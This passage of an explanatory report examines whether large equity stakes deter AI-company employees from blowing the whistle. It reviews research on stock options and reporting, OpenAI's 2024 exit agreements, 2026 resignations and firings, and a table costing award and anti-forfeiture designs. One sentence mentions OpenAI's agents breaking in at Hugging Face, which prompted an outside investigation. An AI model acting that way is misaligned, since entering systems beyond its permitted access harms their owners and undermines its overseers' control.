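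Other differences between companies could produce the same pattern. According to earlier research by Bergman and Jenter, companies tend to pay in options when employees are overly optimistic about the share price. Misreporting inflates the price and could create that optimism, so grants might rise even if managers never thought about whistleblowers. Employees who believe in the company may also be slower to suspect fraud. If fast-growing technology companies grant many options while hospital companies grant few, the availability of qui tam awards in health care could also explain part of the difference in whistleblowing.

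The researchers call their evidence circumstantial because they could not observe employees' motives. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, agreed and also found the evidence "puzzling in several respects". Columbia's press release was less careful, quoting Rajgopal as saying the research shows that even a small increase in stock incentives can make an employee less likely to report. The study found an association consistent with that claim but did not establish causation.

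The study also does not test whether an award could outweigh the stock options. The SEC's program took effect in August 2011, at the end of the period the lawsuits cover, so most of these employees could not have expected an SEC award.

Dyck and colleagues tested nearly the opposite idea, that employees who own stock have a reason to expose fraud because it harms shareholders. They grouped people whose wealth depends on a company's value, or who act for such people, including shareholders, auditors and analysts. This group was no more likely than others to expose fraud. The result did not change when they added employees of companies in the top quarter of the sample by average option holdings, which meant more than $6,699 per employee.

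This is only weak evidence that stock makes no difference. The test measured the combined effect for the whole group, so it could have missed a strong effect among employees. It also provides little evidence about AI developers, because a $10 million stake is about 1,500 times as large as $6,699.

### When the stock vests

An experiment suggests that the timing of vesting matters as well as the amount. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave 211 participants a fraud scenario and asked whether they would report the fraud. The scenario varied whether the stock options were about to vest or would vest much later, and whether they were profitable or worthless at the current share price.

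People with profitable options were more willing to report than people with worthless ones when vesting was near, but less willing when it was far away. The result for distant vesting is more relevant to an AI researcher with several years of valuable stock still to vest, and suggests that they would be less willing to report than someone with nothing at stake.

The first result seems odd, since people with a profit within reach have the most to lose. The researchers suggest that such people want to stop the fraud before it does more damage. But half of those who held stock options said that on discovering the fraud, they would sell their stock if they could. Selling because of secret information about a fraud is illegal insider trading, at private companies as well as listed ones. The apparent willingness to report may therefore partly reflect a plan to sell first.

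An employee of an unlisted developer usually can't carry out that plan, because there is no open market for the shares. A listing would make the plan easier and could lead some employees to keep quiet until they are allowed to sell. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do in a hypothetical company, so these results are at best weak evidence of how real employees would behave.

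### Whether wealth makes people freer to speak

Large stakes could also have the opposite effect once employees have cashed them out. Someone with $10 million in the bank can pay a lawyer, live without a salary for years and ignore threats to their career. Savings should encourage reporting much as higher unemployment benefits did.

Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $10 million to $20 million. Under that assumption, losing $500,000 hurts someone with $1 million about 13 times as much as someone with $10 million, so the richer person should be much less afraid of retaliation. But a $1 million award is also worth only about a seventh as much to the richer person. Wealth thus weakens both the financial fear of retaliation and the appeal of an award, leaving more of the decision to conscience.

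The effect of wealth on the decision depends on whether the wealth is tied to the employer. If one engineer has $10 million in cash and another has $10 million in unvested stock, only the second can lose the money by speaking. In another experiment, Rose, Brink and Norman found that people with unrestricted stock were less willing to report than people with restricted stock. This suggests that owning shares outright does not free people to speak while they still hold the shares, perhaps because the price could fall as soon as they report.

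Some AI researchers have spoken out after becoming financially secure. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably when their stock had already vested. This fits the idea that wealth makes people freer to speak, but it is weak evidence. Long-serving employees also know more about their company and have better reputations, and nobody has counted the rich employees who said nothing. These researchers also took years to become financially secure. If employees become free to speak only after selling their shares, the public may learn of a danger long after the employees did.

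### OpenAI's threat to vested stock

OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 showed how a company can put even vested stock at risk. Departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the promise existed. Vox, which reported on the agreements in May 2024, also found documents that let the company bar former employees from the sales in which they could turn their equity into cash. In the formula, such terms raise g, the chance of losing vested stock, from a level an employee might ignore to near certainty.

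Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign, had worked on AI governance and left in April 2024. He said the equity he was giving up was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. At the odds above, offsetting that loss with an award would have required a recovery of about $46 million. He left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, not to report a fraud, so no recovery was in prospect.

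OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his stake. The company also released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it.

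OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but employees deciding whether to sign could not know that, so signing was the safe choice. The agreements therefore probably silenced some people at no cost to the company. Most departing employees had a strong financial reason to sign, and once they had signed, they could not warn others about the terms. The public learned of the terms largely because one person was willing to lose most of his wealth.

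### Departures and dismissals in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, after four months at the company. He told Mills that employees had to stay for six months before any stock vested, so he left two months before his first shares would have vested. He kept the stock he held in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

Giving up the stock made Coxon's warning more credible. People often suspect AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, although his OpenAI stock still tied part of his wealth to the industry. A large award might have weakened his credibility, since critics could have said he spoke for the money.

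But Coxon could not have earned an award, because there was no violation for a government to fine. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was concerned about what the pressure to race might lead to. His case shows that some people will give up stock to speak publicly, but an employee with four months of service has much less to lose than a colleague whose grants have grown in value for three years.

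In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety or speaking out.

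Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right, but that may not matter much for colleagues with large unvested stakes. An employee who sees three people lose their jobs after a dispute about outside communication will probably raise their estimate of f, even if the company had good reasons. With $12 million unvested, raising f from 10% to 20% adds $1.2 million to the first term of the expected loss. The three researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

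No reward program was likely to pay them either, because METR is not a government agency and sharing information with an evaluator the company invited does not count as a tip to the SEC.

### Ways to pay or protect employees with stock

Governments and donors could respond to large equity stakes in several ways. The table shows the estimated value of each response to the engineer whose expected equity loss is $10 million. The estimates assume an 18.5% chance that the report leads to a $50 million fine, and do not account for the wait for payment.

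| Design | Expected value to the engineer |
|---|---|
| 20% of the fine | $1.85 million |
| Fixed award of $1 million if the report succeeds | $185,000 |
| Replacement of lost stock, at the price before the report | $7 million |
| Replacement of lost stock, at the price after the report | $5.6 million |
| Early payment of $30,000 | at most $30,000 |
| Private support with $500,000 of income and legal fees | $500,000 |
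| Ban on canceling vested stock | $800,000 |
| Same ban, with unvested stock continuing to vest | $5.6 million |

An award set as a share of the fine gives the least incentive to the people with the most stock. To offset the engineer's loss, the award would have to be 108% of the fine, which is more than the company would pay. Such awards would appeal more to contractors, junior employees and people who have already sold their shares. Fines fund the awards, so the government mainly pays for the staff who check the reports. The usual risks are that people file weak claims or strategically delay reporting. If awards became large enough to tempt senior researchers, companies might also tell their employees less, as in the model that the McCombs School of Business describes.

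A fixed award doesn't depend on a fine, so it could reward a warning that comes before anyone has broken a law, and it gives an insider no reason to let a problem grow. But to offset a $10 million loss at an 18.5% chance of success, the award would have to be about $54 million. An award of $1 million would offset an expected loss of up to $185,000, so it would mostly attract employees with little or no stock. Twenty such awards a year would cost $20 million, which taxpayers would have to fund if there were no fines to draw on. People might also look for the most trivial violation that qualifies, since the award wouldn't increase with the seriousness of the violation.

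Replacing lost stock is aimed directly at senior employees. It could pay anyone who lost their stock because they reported in good faith, whether or not the government won a case. Because payment would be nearly certain, it is worth much more to the engineer than a share of a fine. But replacing $7 million each for ten employees a year would cost $70 million annually, and the cost would rise with the companies' valuations.

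Choosing the price at which to replace the stock is a serious problem. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of stock and knows that the company has inflated its value through fraud. If a fund paid the price from before the report, the employee could get $5 million for nearly worthless shares by reporting the fraud and getting fired. Paying the price from after the report removes most of this temptation. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work might still report something minor to save their stock, so the fund would need to establish why the company fired them.

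Early payments like the Justice Department's are too small to influence anyone with a large stake. The $30,000 maximum is 0.3% of the engineer's expected loss. But these payments could help a contractor who tests models for an hourly wage, or a data center technician who sees chips being shipped to a forbidden destination. A hundred payments at the maximum would cost only $3 million. However, if agencies paid when a tip arrived instead of waiting for criminal charges, people could file many tips just to collect the payments.

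A private fund that pays for lawyers and living expenses would mainly help people who already want to speak but cannot afford to. It could support someone who is concerned about legal conduct, and it could pay within weeks. At $500,000 per person, helping 20 people a year would cost donors $10 million. The engineer would still lose far more than the fund provided. A rival developer, or an investor betting that the share price would fall, could use such a fund to encourage damaging accusations. Publishing the donors' names would reduce this risk, as would paying the same amount whatever the person goes on to say. The fund would also have to choose whom to support before a court had examined the evidence, so it would sometimes back people who were mistaken.

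A ban on forfeiture would make it illegal to cancel an employee's stock, or block its sale, because the employee had reported a concern. It would cost the government little, and would cost companies nothing if they never planned to do this. It would matter most to people leaving with vested stock, as Kokotajlo did. It would help the engineer much less, because most of the engineer's expected loss comes from unvested stock. The law could go further and require that stock keep vesting after a dismissal until a court decides whether the dismissal was retaliation. This would cover more than half of the engineer's loss, at the employer's expense.

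The stronger version would also be easier to abuse. An employee about to be dismissed for good reason could report a weak concern and keep earning stock worth millions while the case continued. As a safeguard, a neutral third party could hold the newly vested shares and return them to the company if the employee lost. But a four-year dispute would outlast most grants, so all the stock the employee had left to earn could depend on whether a court believed the company's reason for the dismissal.
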